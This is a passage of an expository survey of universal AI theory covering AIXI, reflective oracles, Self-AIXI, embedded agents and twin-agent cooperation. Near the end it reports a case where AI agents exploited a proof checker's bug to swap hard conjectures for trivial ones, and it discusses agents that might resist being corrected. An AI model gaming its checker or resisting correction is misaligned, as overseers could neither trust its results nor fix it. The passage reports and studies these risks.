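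The self-modelling agent also restores the division into actions and observations that Orseau and Ring removed, since it needs both for its record. It is still a program that a designer could choose as π₁, and its value would still depend on ρ, so it doesn't replace their framework. The designer may also know about dangers that the agent can't learn from experience. Training can teach the agent how harmful a broken wheel is, but its record can never include a round after its own destruction. The designer's ρ can include those rounds, so a program likely to destroy itself can get a low value before anyone runs it.

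## Universal agents that treat themselves as part of the world

Hibbard's agent learns about itself from a record of how its past actions turned out, and it uses approximations so that a machine could in principle run it. Other researchers have kept AIXI's unlimited computation but changed its list of possible worlds so that it can include worlds that contain the agent.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

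AIXI's hypotheses are worlds whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never decrease. A program can approximate AIXI's mixture of these worlds in the same way, but not AIXI's choices. To choose between two levers, AIXI must determine which has the higher expected reward. A program that approximates both rewards from below might have reached 0.50 for the left lever and 0.49 for the right, but it can't determine whether the estimate for the right lever will rise further.

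Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI is not even *limit computable*. A problem is limit computable if some program's successive guesses eventually settle on the right answer, even if nothing indicates when they have settled. A version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit computable, but it is still harder to compute than its own hypotheses.

So no world that contains an AIXI is on AIXI's list of possible worlds. If two AIXIs share a warehouse, neither has a true hypothesis about its surroundings, because those include the other AIXI. Their hypotheses lack a grain of truth, so the usual proof that their predictions converge no longer applies. They might still predict each other well, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

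Adding the missing hypotheses one at a time doesn't work. If two players each have a list of policies that the other might be following, player A's best policy may not be on player B's list. Adding it changes what B expects, which may change B's own best policy to one that isn't on A's list. Adding that policy to A's list may then change A's best policy again. The players need a list that already contains the best policies of agents who use that same list.

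Such a list would be valuable. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players with a grain of truth end up playing close to a *Nash equilibrium* in a repeated game where they know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program will ever stop. It can't answer the same questions about programs that consult it. That requires a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation, and so on without end. An AIXI built at any level of this hierarchy is still too hard for the worlds on its list to compute.

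Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a way around this in 2015. Their *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?" about programs that consult the same oracle.

This seems to lead to a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability greater than one half. It then outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if the oracle answers no, so either answer is wrong.

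The solution is to let the oracle answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. Let r be the chance that it answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above one half, the oracle would always have to answer yes, so 1 − r would be 0. If 1 − r were below one half, the oracle would always have to answer no, so 1 − r would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle gives consistent answers about all such programs at once.

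With this oracle, an agent can compare two levers by writing a program that outputs 1 more than half the time only if the left lever is better, then asking the oracle about that program. If the levers are equally good, the oracle's answer may be random, which does no harm. An AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle is therefore itself a program with access to the oracle, and so is any world made up of such agents and a computable environment. The agent and its environment are now at the same level of computability, and the hypotheses of each *reflective AIXI* include worlds that contain several such agents.

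Jan Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. This is one reason Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI. A program that makes some random choices can approximate reflective AIXI better and better the longer it runs, and no one has shown this for the original AIXI.

Some programs run forever without producing an output, and the oracle has to assign their missing probability to 0 or 1. It can divide this probability between the two arbitrarily, and the division need not depend on simplicity.

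### An agent that is unsure of its own policy

Reflective AIXI can have a true hypothesis about a world full of agents like itself, but its hypotheses still cover only the world outside it. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, also has a list of policies it might be following. It observes its own actions and updates this list the same way it updates its beliefs about the environment.

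Self-AIXI uses these beliefs to plan only its next action, whereas AIXI plans up to a horizon. It assumes that afterwards it will behave as its self-model predicts. As the self-model learns that the agent always makes this one-step improvement, the predicted future behaviour improves too. Planning one step on top of that prediction amounts to planning two steps, then three, and under certain assumptions Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's.

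One assumption is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is on its own list. Catt and colleagues didn't show that such a list exists, but reflective oracles provide one. Another assumption, which can fail, is roughly that the agent's predictions of its own behaviour are not much worse in situations it avoids than in those it enters.

Suppose a robot that plans one step ahead can earn 3 points by staying in its aisle. It could instead earn 10 points by going through a door and then up a ramp, but it gets nothing if it goes through the door and doesn't climb. Its self-model gives only a 20% chance that it would climb, so going through the door seems to be worth 2 points, and the robot stays in the aisle. If it went through, one step of planning would be enough for it to choose the ramp. But it never does, so it may never correct the 20% estimate. A robot that planned two steps ahead would get the 10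 points, but it would make the same mistake if the route to the reward had more steps.

A good self-model might predict from the robot's other choices that it would take the ramp. Catt and colleagues hoped that the assumption would hold for all reasonable lists of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues prove that it does not, using a construction based on Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors. For any fixed number of planning steps, some reference machine and computable environment keep the agent from ever approaching the best behaviour by its own standards, even with a grain of truth. An agent that plans further ahead as time passes avoids the problem.

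### One distribution for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI's beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment, so its actions give it no evidence about its surroundings. Wyeth and Hutter study *Joint AIXI*, a variant that removes this separation in the most direct way, by applying the universal prior to the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts as though one program had produced them all. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under this distribution. Researchers had generally assumed that this idea fails, but nobody had proved it.

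Joint AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so none of them is the process that produces its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

The test world for joint AIXI is about as simple as possible. In each round the agent chooses 0 or 1, and the percept is a copy of that choice. A person would see the pattern within a few rounds. But for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percept keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1, no matter how many rounds have passed. If it dropped to 0.9 a hundred times, the probability assigned to the whole run of percepts would be at most 0.00003. Over an endless run, that probability falls to zero.

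This can't happen to ordinary AIXI. The copying world is one of its hypotheses and predicts every percept correctly, so the probability that AIXI gives to the whole run never falls below that world's starting weight. Ordinary AIXI judges hypotheses only by how well they predict percepts. In joint AIXI's distribution, a hypothesis that includes the copying rule also loses weight when it predicts actions badly, and the adversary picks actions that no program can predict.

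Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. *Normalisation* corrects this by dividing each probability by their total. If the correct percept has a probability of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.01, the correct one rises to 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that after normalisation the agent learns to predict every deterministic environment in its class, whatever the actions, as long as percepts keep coming. It follows that in the copying world the original distribution was giving weight to the possibility that there would be no next percept, and little to the wrong percept.

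Wyeth and Hutter think a similar result is unlikely to hold for environments that involve chance, but this is an open problem. The theorem shows that harmful action sequences can make joint AIXI's beliefs go wrong, but they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such sequences itself. In the copying world, the percept is the reward, so an agent that understood the rule would always choose 1, and a constant sequence is very easy to predict.

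Sequence models trained on whole transcripts predict actions and responses together. Suwandi (2026) argues in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that this doesn't automatically give them a good model of how the world responds to actions.

### Hypotheses about universes

Meulemans and colleagues also put actions and percepts into one distribution, but they choose the list of hypotheses so that it includes the agent. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, which gives the probability of both the agent's actions and its percepts. In each round, the agent updates its beliefs on its own action and then on the percept that follows.

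If w(λ | h) is the weight of universe λ after history h, then choosing action a changes it to

w(λ | h a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / P(a | h)

where P(a | h) is the probability that the whole mixture gave to that action. The prediction for the next percept uses the new weights:

P(e | h a) = Σ w(λ | h a) · λ(e | h a)

An action can therefore change the agent's expectations in two ways. It may have effects within each universe, and it is also evidence about which universe the agent is in.

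For example, two robots of the same model reach a junction at the same moment. One is the agent, which considers two universes, L and R, equally likely. Each robot turns left with probability 0.9 in universe L and 0.1 in universe R, and within each universe their choices are independent. Before acting, the agent gives the other robot a 50% chance of turning left. If the agent turns left, the weight it gives universe L rises to 0.9, and the other robot's chance of turning left becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Self-AIXI, given the same information divided into separate lists, would stay at 50%.

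Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection by comparing the weight of a universe with the product of the separate weights of its policy π and its environment ν:

S = log₂ [w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν))]

For universe L this is log₂ [0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)], or 1 bit. They call S the *degree of functional similarity*, because it is positive when the agent expects its surroundings to contain something that works as it does. The connection can improve predictions. The agent's total prediction loss in universe L is at most 1 bit, compared with at most 2 bits for an agent with separate lists. These are upper limits, so the actual losses could be closer together or even equal. But on average over the universes that the agent considers possible, connected beliefs never predict worse than the separate beliefs derived from them.

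A preference for simplicity produces such connections without anyone having to add them. Two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, but an agent and its copy take little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the universal prior always contains agents and environments that are as similar as one likes, whatever the reference machine, which is unusual because so many results about universal priors depend on the machine. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that a particular agent will give much weight to the idea that a particular neighbour resembles it.

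### A list that includes its own user

The agent still needs a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues offer two constructions, and each has a price.

The first uses reflective oracles. If the universes are programs with access to such an oracle, the agent's own policy is also a program of this kind, even if it plans over an infinite horizon. Different agents can have different priors. But the oracle's arbitrary treatment of programs that never produce an output affects the agent's predictions.

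The other construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, is new. It is a predictor that averages over all programs of a certain type, and these programs can query the predictor's own probabilities, typically to check whether it gives the next bit a probability greater than p of being 1. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent predictor of this kind exists, although there may be more than one. It gives no weight to outputs that never arrive, which makes it closer to Solomonoff's original theory. However, all the agents have to share one prior, and a program can query the predictor only a limited number of times for each output. An agent therefore can't compute its best action exactly, but it can approximate it, planning further ahead and more precisely over time.

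In both constructions, an agent's predictions about itself and its neighbours converge on the truth. The agent does not have to work through "I expect that you expect that I expect" step by step, because the list already includes universes in which agents make such predictions about one another.

The agents' behaviour then approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that actually happens. If the agents see different things, the definition must also account for their private histories.

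An agent can be right about everything that actually happens and still be entirely wrong about actions it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in the general setting, where agents also have to learn what their rewards are, any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium of this kind for some set of beliefs. For example, two robots that stand still all day are in equilibrium if each is convinced that it would lose all future reward by moving. Agents that reach such an equilibrium may therefore still do badly. In a repeated game, players who know the payoffs and start with the same mixture come close to a stronger kind of equilibrium, in which everyone agrees on how the others would respond to a change of policy.

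### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

The clearest case where these agents behave differently is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of the agent. Meulemans and colleagues use the following payoffs, shown from one agent's side.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

If the agent treats its twin's move as independent of its own, defecting earns exactly 1 point more whichever move the twin makes. If it is certain that the twin will make the same choice, it can only get 2 points by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better.

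The agent may not know that it faces a copy. In a repeated version, Meulemans and colleagues have two identical agents that care only about the current round. Each begins with a probability α that the other is a copy, and otherwise takes it to be a stranger whose policy is an independent draw from a list. Let m be the chance that a stranger would have made all the moves seen so far. A copy would have matched the agent's moves for certain, so the probability that the other is a copy becomes

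c = α / (α + (1 − α) · m)

Let p be the chance that a stranger cooperates in the next round. Cooperating is worth 2c + 2p(1 − c), and defecting is worth c + (1 + 2p)(1 − c). Cooperating is therefore worth 2c − 1 more than defecting, whatever p is, so the agent cooperates when it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

The table takes α to be 20% and uses made-up values for m.

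| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that a stranger would have done the same | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 45% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 56% | Cooperate |

Both agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. Each further match makes it more likely that the other agent is a copy. An opponent that isn't a copy but had matched the agent's moves by chance could take advantage of it only once, since a single mismatch reduces the probability of a copy to zero and the agent goes back to defecting.

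The outcome depends on α. Some strangers defect forever, so m never falls to zero. If m never fell below 0.1, an agent with α below about 9% would keep defecting against its own copy forever, which is also an equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity supports a large α, but whoever sets the prior in effect decides whether the twins cooperate.

### The causal objection

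A causal decision theorist would object, as in Newcomb's problem, that the agent should defect and take the extra point, because its choice can't affect its twin's move even if cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues cite the philosopher David Lewis, who discussed the game in 1979, for the view that defection is the only rational choice.

They knowingly take the other side. Their agent follows *evidential decision theory*, choosing the action that would be the best news. They chose this theory because it makes cooperation possible in such cases, and because it needs ordinary conditional probabilities, which current prediction models estimate. Neither reason addresses the worry from the case of the robots with safety checks, that an agent might avoid caution because choosing it would be bad news.

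The worry shrinks as the agent learns to predict itself, since an action it fully expected gives it little new information. But the worry remains for actions the agent doesn't take. Once the twins have settled into cooperating, each is nearly certain that it will cooperate again, and its estimate of the value of defecting depends on the few universes in which it would defect. Suppose the other twin also defects in a share s of these universes, by weight. Defecting then seems to be worth 3 − 2s, against 2 for cooperating, so cooperation lasts only if s is more than one half. Experience of mutual cooperation doesn't test whether it is. Meulemans and colleagues require the mixture to give every action some probability, which ensures that the agent can estimate the value of defecting. An agent in the five-and-ten problem that is certain of its own choice has no such estimate for the alternative.

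A separated agent can also end up cooperating with its twin. Meulemans and colleagues describe one whose hypotheses include an environment that copies its moves. The agent comes to believe, falsely, that its cooperation *causes* the other player to cooperate, but its predictions are correct. Meulemans and colleagues say it is harder to justify giving much weight to this hypothesis than to the idea of a twin. That isn't obvious, because Wyeth and Hutter use the same copying rule as their simplest possible environment, so the universal prior should favour it too. Ordinary AIXI may therefore also cooperate with its twin because of this false belief.

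Whether a designer should make the program cooperate or defect depends on how many machines will run it. If both machines run the same program, each earns 2 points if the program cooperates and 1 if it defects. If the other machine's program is already fixed, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating. The causal theorist's argument is right about the second situation. In the first, the agent's evidential reasoning leads it to cooperate, which is also what the designer would choose.

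### How much of the designer's picture returns

Orseau and Ring's designer has to predict what the world will do to a program and what the program will do in return. The agents in this section can handle the part of this task that concerns minds, which AIXI could not do reliably. With a suitable oracle, an agent can have a true hypothesis about a world that contains it, and about others that are predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues' agents can also use their own behaviour to learn about neighbours that resemble them.

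These models still leave out the computational limits of real machines. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI's unlimited computation a serious limitation, and they say it is unclear how such an agent would treat repeated self-improvement. For example, it has no use for a faster processor. The reflective universal inductor restricts how often a program may consult it, but only to make the mathematics work, and a program may still compute for any length of time between queries.

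Meulemans and colleagues' theorems also do not cover the Heating Up game, because their true universe consists of a policy joined to an environment that receives only the agent's actions, not the heat it produces.

A universe predicts the agent's actions without specifying what produces them, so it can describe damage and other changes to the agent, such as a robot behaving differently after a technician replaces its code. An agent that relies on its self-model could take this into account, and would have a reason to visit the technician if it expected to work faster afterwards. An agent that plans every future action itself doesn't use the self-model, and assumes that it will remain in control of its actions. The convergence theorems assume that the original policy keeps running, so they don't apply once something else has overwritten the robot's code.

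Death can at least be represented formally. If a universe's probabilities for the next action or percept add up to less than 1, Meulemans and colleagues allow the remainder to be read as the probability that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. Suwandi notes that missing probability can also represent ignorance about what comes next, and that the two interpretations require different ways of calculating value. Some of the repairs remove the missing probability, so the repaired agents can't consider that their history might end. A reflective oracle assigns the missing probability to ordinary outputs, and normalisation, which lets joint AIXI learn deterministic worlds, spreads it over the remaining percepts.

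The reflective universal inductor still allows for the agent's end, but treats it as the end of the whole universe. When a forklift crushes a warehouse robot, the warehouse still has parcels to deliver and an owner who cares whether they arrive. Orseau and Ring's utility function can count those parcels, but an agent whose reward is part of what it perceives cannot value anything that happens after its last percept.

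## What each approach offers to people who build AI

Nobody can run AIXI, and nobody can calculate Orseau and Ring's ρ for a program that will learn more about the world than its designers know. People who build AI can still use both theories as guides to what to train, what to measure and what might go wrong.

### An upper limit on learning

Genewein and colleagues argue for the universal approach in their 2026 report on how AI might develop after it reaches the level of a typical person. They extrapolate from today's systems, but because later systems may be very different, they also reason down from AIXI, which they treat as the upper limit of machine intelligence.

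One such limit is on data efficiency, or how much a system can learn from a given amount of experience. AIXI uses Solomonoff's predictor, and no predictor makes smaller total errors on average over all computable worlds when simpler worlds count for more. Another method can still learn faster in particular worlds.

AIXI is hard to compare fairly with an existing language model because AIXI starts with no experience, while the model has already been trained on much of the internet. Genewein and colleagues say AIXI should be compared either with the model's whole training procedure or, once AIXI has seen the same data, with the finished model. Even then, a specialised system may do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests. The theory guarantees only that AIXI eventually outperforms other systems as the set of tasks grows broader.

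Genewein and colleagues also see a version of AIXI's predictor in the way companies now train models. A language model learns by predicting the next word or part of a word, and its loss is larger when it gave the right one a lower probability. A probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits, and a good code could store the word in 3 bits, so learning to predict text amounts to learning to compress it. On this view, training a huge model on a huge range of text is universal prediction with limited resources, and it comes closer to the ideal as models grow. Following AIXI's formula, the next step would be to add a planner that searches for the actions with the best predicted results. Developers give models tools and extra computation for planning, but Genewein and colleagues leave open how well this does what AIXI's planner does.

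They say the theory isn't the main force behind modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't show an engineer how to build a modern engine. They see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to taking current methods well past human level, but they call the arguments for this incomplete and inconclusive. Today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

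*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that low prediction loss doesn't show that a language model weights programs by length. AIXI's guarantees come from that weighting, so a model that reaches a low loss on familiar text in some other way might be poorly prepared for an unfamiliar world.

Genewein and colleagues concede that averaging over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant for ours, but narrowing the set requires strong assumptions. Ruling out every task of no human interest would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, while giving such tasks less weight does much less harm. If a designer mistakenly makes the true world's weight a thousand times smaller, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most about 10 extra bits in total, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

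### Why a good predictor can still make bad plans

A trained model only approximates the ideal predictor, and giving a world too little weight in the training data can cause much more error for the model than for the ideal predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates how much more. Let w be the world's weight in the training data, and η the model's average excess loss compared with the ideal predictor. Ignoring constant factors, the ideal predictor's total error in that world is at most log₂(1/w), and the model's own mistakes can add as much as η/w.

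| World's weight | Limit for the ideal predictor | Extra error possible if η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000 |

The extra error can be this large because training averages over all the data. A mistake that affects one training run in a million hardly changes the average, so training does little to remove it. The paper proves that no better limit holds in general.

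Suwandi shows that planning makes matters worse, because the planner's choices determine which situations the model must predict. Suppose a warehouse robot went through the loading bay in only one of every 1,000 training runs, where it would always hit a forklift, and the model gives that collision a 50% probability. The error is 1 bit on each of those runs but only 0.001 bits on average, so the model appears excellent. If the planner then sends the robot through the loading bay on every trip, the error is 1 bit every time. A planner tends to choose such situations because it selects the actions with the best predicted results, and some of those predictions are best only because the model is too optimistic. Rare actions and rare worlds can also combine, which multiplies the possible error.

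Suwandi also gives a limit that a designer could in principle use. If a plan's total reward lies between 0 and 1, the error in its predicted value is at most

δ + √(c · η · ln 2 / 2)

The designer chooses the threshold c, and δ is the chance that the plan leads to a situation it reaches more than c times as often as the training runs did. With η = 0.001, c = 10 and δ = 2%, the error is at most about 0.08. The robot that always uses the loading bay goes there 1,000 times as often as in training. Setting c to 1,000 makes δ zero but raises the limit on the error to about 0.59. A plan that the model values at 0.5 could therefore be worth nothing, as this robot's plan is.

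A low measured training loss doesn't guarantee that η is low, because η is an average over all the runs that could have happened and the measured loss covers only those that did. The same problem affects proposals for agents that hand control to a human mentor when their predicted value falls too low. An agent with an optimistic model would hand over too late. Suwandi derives a cautious threshold that prevents missed handovers, provided the model's errors stay within known limits.

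### A world that is always bigger than the agent

AIXI can in theory settle on the right predictions because the true world is among its hypotheses, but an agent much smaller than its world may never be able to. In 2024, Javed and Sutton gave the name *big world hypothesis* to the idea that the world is bigger than the agent. If the hypothesis is right, an agent may do best to keep adapting to its current surroundings. For example, a robot that can store only one floor plan could redraw it each time it changed floors.

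Researchers often study this by limiting an agent's memory, computation or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such limits can be arbitrary and that they get in the way of making agents larger, a major source of progress in machine learning. They want a limit that remains however large the agent becomes.

An agent modelled as a finite part of a world like the Game of Life is an *automaton*, a machine with a finite number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them and producing outputs. An automaton with three on/off cells has eight internal states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within eight steps and then repeat itself, so it can't produce a pattern that takes nine steps to repeat. A fourth cell would raise the limit to sixteen steps, but an agent with any finite number of cells will still have some behaviour it can't produce.

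Being part of the world limits the agent in two other ways. It can't be arbitrarily small, so it can't sense or change the world in the finest detail. And one step of the agent's computation may take several steps of the world.

Interactivity, their goal for such an agent, is the first complexity in this table minus the second. Behaviour includes inputs and outputs. The figures are made-up examples of how the measure works.

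| Behaviour | Complexity of the future | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticks like a clock | 20 bits | 5 bits | 15 bits |
| Follows a series of coin tosses | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |
| Follows a detailed map it has learned | 1,000 bits | 100 bits | 900 bits |

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's maximum interactivity is at most about its capacity and at least some fraction of it. They also claim, separately from the proof, that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting, but they admit this is speculative.

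### Rewarding an agent for learning

No program can compute interactivity, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. The agent has a predictor for its own future inputs and outputs, and they compare two copies of this predictor over the next few steps. One stays frozen while the other keeps learning. The score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. For example, if the frozen copy's squared errors are 4, 4 and 4, and the learning copy's are 4, 2 and 1, the score is 12 − 7 = 5. Random behaviour scores close to zero because learning doesn't help to predict it, and trivial behaviour scores zero because neither copy makes mistakes.

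An agent trying to maximise this score provably does worse if it stops learning. If its predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If its policy stops changing, its behaviour becomes a fixed process that the predictor could eventually learn completely.

The argument about the policy is less rigorous than the one about the predictor, since it assumes the predictor can learn to predict whatever the fixed policy does. The result is also less surprising than it may sound, because the score rewards the agent for learning.

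The experiment removes the outside world, so the agent observes only its own last action. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network, the policy, turns each action into the next one, while a linear predictor learns to predict future actions. At every step, the agent simulates its next ten actions, measures the errors of a frozen predictor and a learning one, and adjusts the policy to increase the difference between those errors. It then takes one action and updates the predictor.

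Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network. A deep linear network has several layers but can only compute linear functions. A ReLU network, which is common in practice, sets negative values to zero between layers, so it can compute many more functions. The linear network sustained its interactivity. Its actions formed a changing wave that a fixed linear function could predict briefly, but only a function that kept changing could predict for long. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Widening the linear network helped slightly, while adding layers helped a great deal but also made its behaviour oscillate more.

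The linear networks' advantage may not extend to continual learning in general. The predictor was linear too, which may have favoured a linear policy. The networks had at most four layers, but training had to work back through ten simulated actions, so the calculation was effectively up to forty layers deep. Lewandowski and colleagues say that instability at this depth could partly explain the difference. The task is also synthetic, and because the agent observes only itself, the experiment can't show whether interactivity goes with useful behaviour. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour that needs no more than that, including behaviour that earns reward, but they don't test this.

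Still, the task needs no data or simulated world, and a standard kind of network fails it, so it could be a convenient early test for continual learning methods. Current models need such methods because developers usually freeze their parameters before release.

### Charging for observation, action, computation and memory

Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, puts the agent's limits into its goal. The agent earns a reward for learning progress, which is how much its latest update improved its predictions of recent observations. It then pays for the resources it used:

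score in one round = learning progress − λ_O · observation − λ_E · action − λ_C · computation − λ_M · memory

Each λ is the amount subtracted from the agent's score per unit of a resource used, and the agent maximises the discounted total of these scores. Suppose three more camera images would add 0.5 to a robot's learning progress. If λ is 0.1 per image, they are worth taking because they raise the score by 0.2, but if λ is 0.2, they lower it by 0.1. The agent can also use resources to change its own limits, for example by improving a sensor.

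Csaky proposes five hypotheses and specifies what would count against each. One is that learning progress and useful control of the world tend to rise together across a wide range of tasks. It would count against this if better predictions didn't improve control on important tasks. Another is that an agent that decides from moment to moment whether to observe, act or deliberate will do better than one on a fixed schedule with the same total budget. Results from Muppidi and colleagues' real-time games offer some support for this, since choosing the planning time for each situation worked better than any fixed time. But their agents had a different goal and weren't penalized separately for using each resource.

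The planned tests begin in grid worlds with noisy or delayed sensors, then move to interactive puzzles, and then to large models that handle images, text and actions. The paper is a working draft and reports no results from these tests. Csaky warns that running time and counts of words or operations are imperfect measures of the energy a system uses.

### Four design questions

The approaches give different answers to four questions that anyone designing an agent has to settle.

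| | AIXI | Orseau and Ring's program | Lewandowski and colleagues' agent | Csaky's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to optimise | Total reward | Any utility the designer can define | Interactivity | Learning progress minus costs |
| What to assume about the world | It is computable and probably simple | Whatever the designer puts into ρ | It can run any computation and follows one local rule | The agent sees only part of it |
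| How to count computation | It is free | As physical events in the world | Through the agent's size and the steps the world needs to run it | At a price per unit |
| How to treat damage | It can't happen to the agent | As one of the outcomes in ρ | As another input | No outside event can cause it |

**What to optimise.** Designers can easily give an agent a reward, but the agent may find an easy way to earn it without doing what they wanted. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures, with an automated checker judging the proofs. When the problems got hard, one agent found a bug that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The reward was the checker's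 verdict, but the designers wanted proofs of the original conjectures. Orseau and Ring's utility function u could be defined directly in terms of those proofs, so that it correctly ranked a cheating program below an honest one. The designers would still need a way to find out which programs cheat.

Genewein and colleagues discuss knowledge-seeking as an alternative to reward. Such an agent would resist the delusion box, and they think it would also avoid irreversible changes. It might favour cooperation too, because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up.

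**How much to assume.** *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that there can be no universal method of prediction. If so, every builder has to judge which worlds to prepare for. In practice, the universal approach comes close to relying on such a judgement too. To choose a reference machine, Genewein and colleagues suggest training a model on as much data as possible from interesting sources. Someone has to decide which sources are interesting, and that decision partly serves the same purpose as the designer's ρ.

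The limit of η/w is a reason to make the decision carefully, since a trained model may be least accurate in the situations that appear least often in its data. Genewein and colleagues note that strong assumptions help a system learn from less data and search fewer possibilities, as they do for a chess engine. But if the assumptions are too narrow, they also cap the system's performance at a level that more computation can't raise.

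**How to count computation.** Simple approximations of AIXI need very rapidly increasing computation for steady gains in intelligence. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) calls Solomonoff induction "completely unsuitable for any practical implementation" and replaces Kolmogorov complexity with measures that are much easier to compute. One is the size of a sequence after compression by LZ77, which replaces repeated stretches with references to earlier ones. The paper's predictors give up universality, but on highly repetitive sequences they are guaranteed to make few mistakes while taking little more time than it takes to read the data, so the guarantee holds on a real computer.

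In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, Li (2026) rejects the idea of universal intelligence and defines an agent by its limits on memory, computation and bandwidth. The best way to represent such limits depends on the machine. A price on computation suits a company that rents computing time by the hour, while bounded optimality suits a robot that has to act before a deadline. Neither fits the Heating Up game, where computing changes the world. In Csaky's equations, the world's next state depends on its present state and the agent's physical action, but not on how much the agent computed. A price would discourage a calculation that produces heat by the same amount whether or not the room had a thermometer.

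An agent can be part of a model world without being at risk in it. In Csaky's equations, the agent's sensors, actuators and computing capacity change only by chance or through its own choices, so a forklift can't break its camera. In Lewandowski and colleagues' automaton, an incoming glider is only another observation to the agent, even if it erases everything the agent has learned. Of the four, only Orseau and Ring's formula lets a designer predict the agent's destruction and say how bad it would be.

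Damage may matter less for software than for robots because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, people can copy a program together with its memory and restore both after a failure. With a good backup, a separated model is closer to the truth. But a backup can't deliver the parcels that a crushed robot was carrying, and it doesn't help if someone has altered it too.

Designers also want some outside changes to succeed. A technician who corrects a robot's program and an intruder who corrupts it both replace the agent's code, and Orseau and Ring's formula distinguishes them only by the value u assigns to the results. An agent that pursues its own goal may resist both, since either could stop it from achieving that goal. Genewein and colleagues cite theoretical methods for making agents accept correction or remain indifferent to interruption, including one that Orseau and Stuart Armstrong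 published in 2016, but say that turning these methods into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems is still an open problem.

### What has reached working systems

The clearest example of a system built from the universal theory is MC-AIXI, which Joel Veness and colleagues introduced in 2011. It replaces the universal mixture with a mixture of context trees, which predict each new symbol from the ones just before it. It samples some possible futures at random instead of averaging over all of them.

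The theory has also suggested new kinds of training data. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* credits earlier researchers with the idea of training neural networks on the output of programs of limited length and running time. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) explains why this could work. If the real data come from a source in a class of computable models, a predictor that gives weight to every model in the class can be proved to predict as well as the true source in the limit of large data. Universal theory has also influenced testing through SuperARC, a benchmark that generates tasks at different levels of Kolmogorov complexity.

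Ordinary language-model training is a weaker example. Viewing it as approximate universal prediction may explain why it works, but Genewein and colleagues themselves say the theory wasn't the main reason people developed it.

On the embedded side, Lewandowski and colleagues turned interactivity into a learning algorithm and ran it, but only on a task without an outside world. Csaky's agent is only a proposal. Orseau and Ring report no system designed with their formula. A company that tries several programs and installs the one it expects to work best is informally applying their standard, but engineers did this long before the formula existed.
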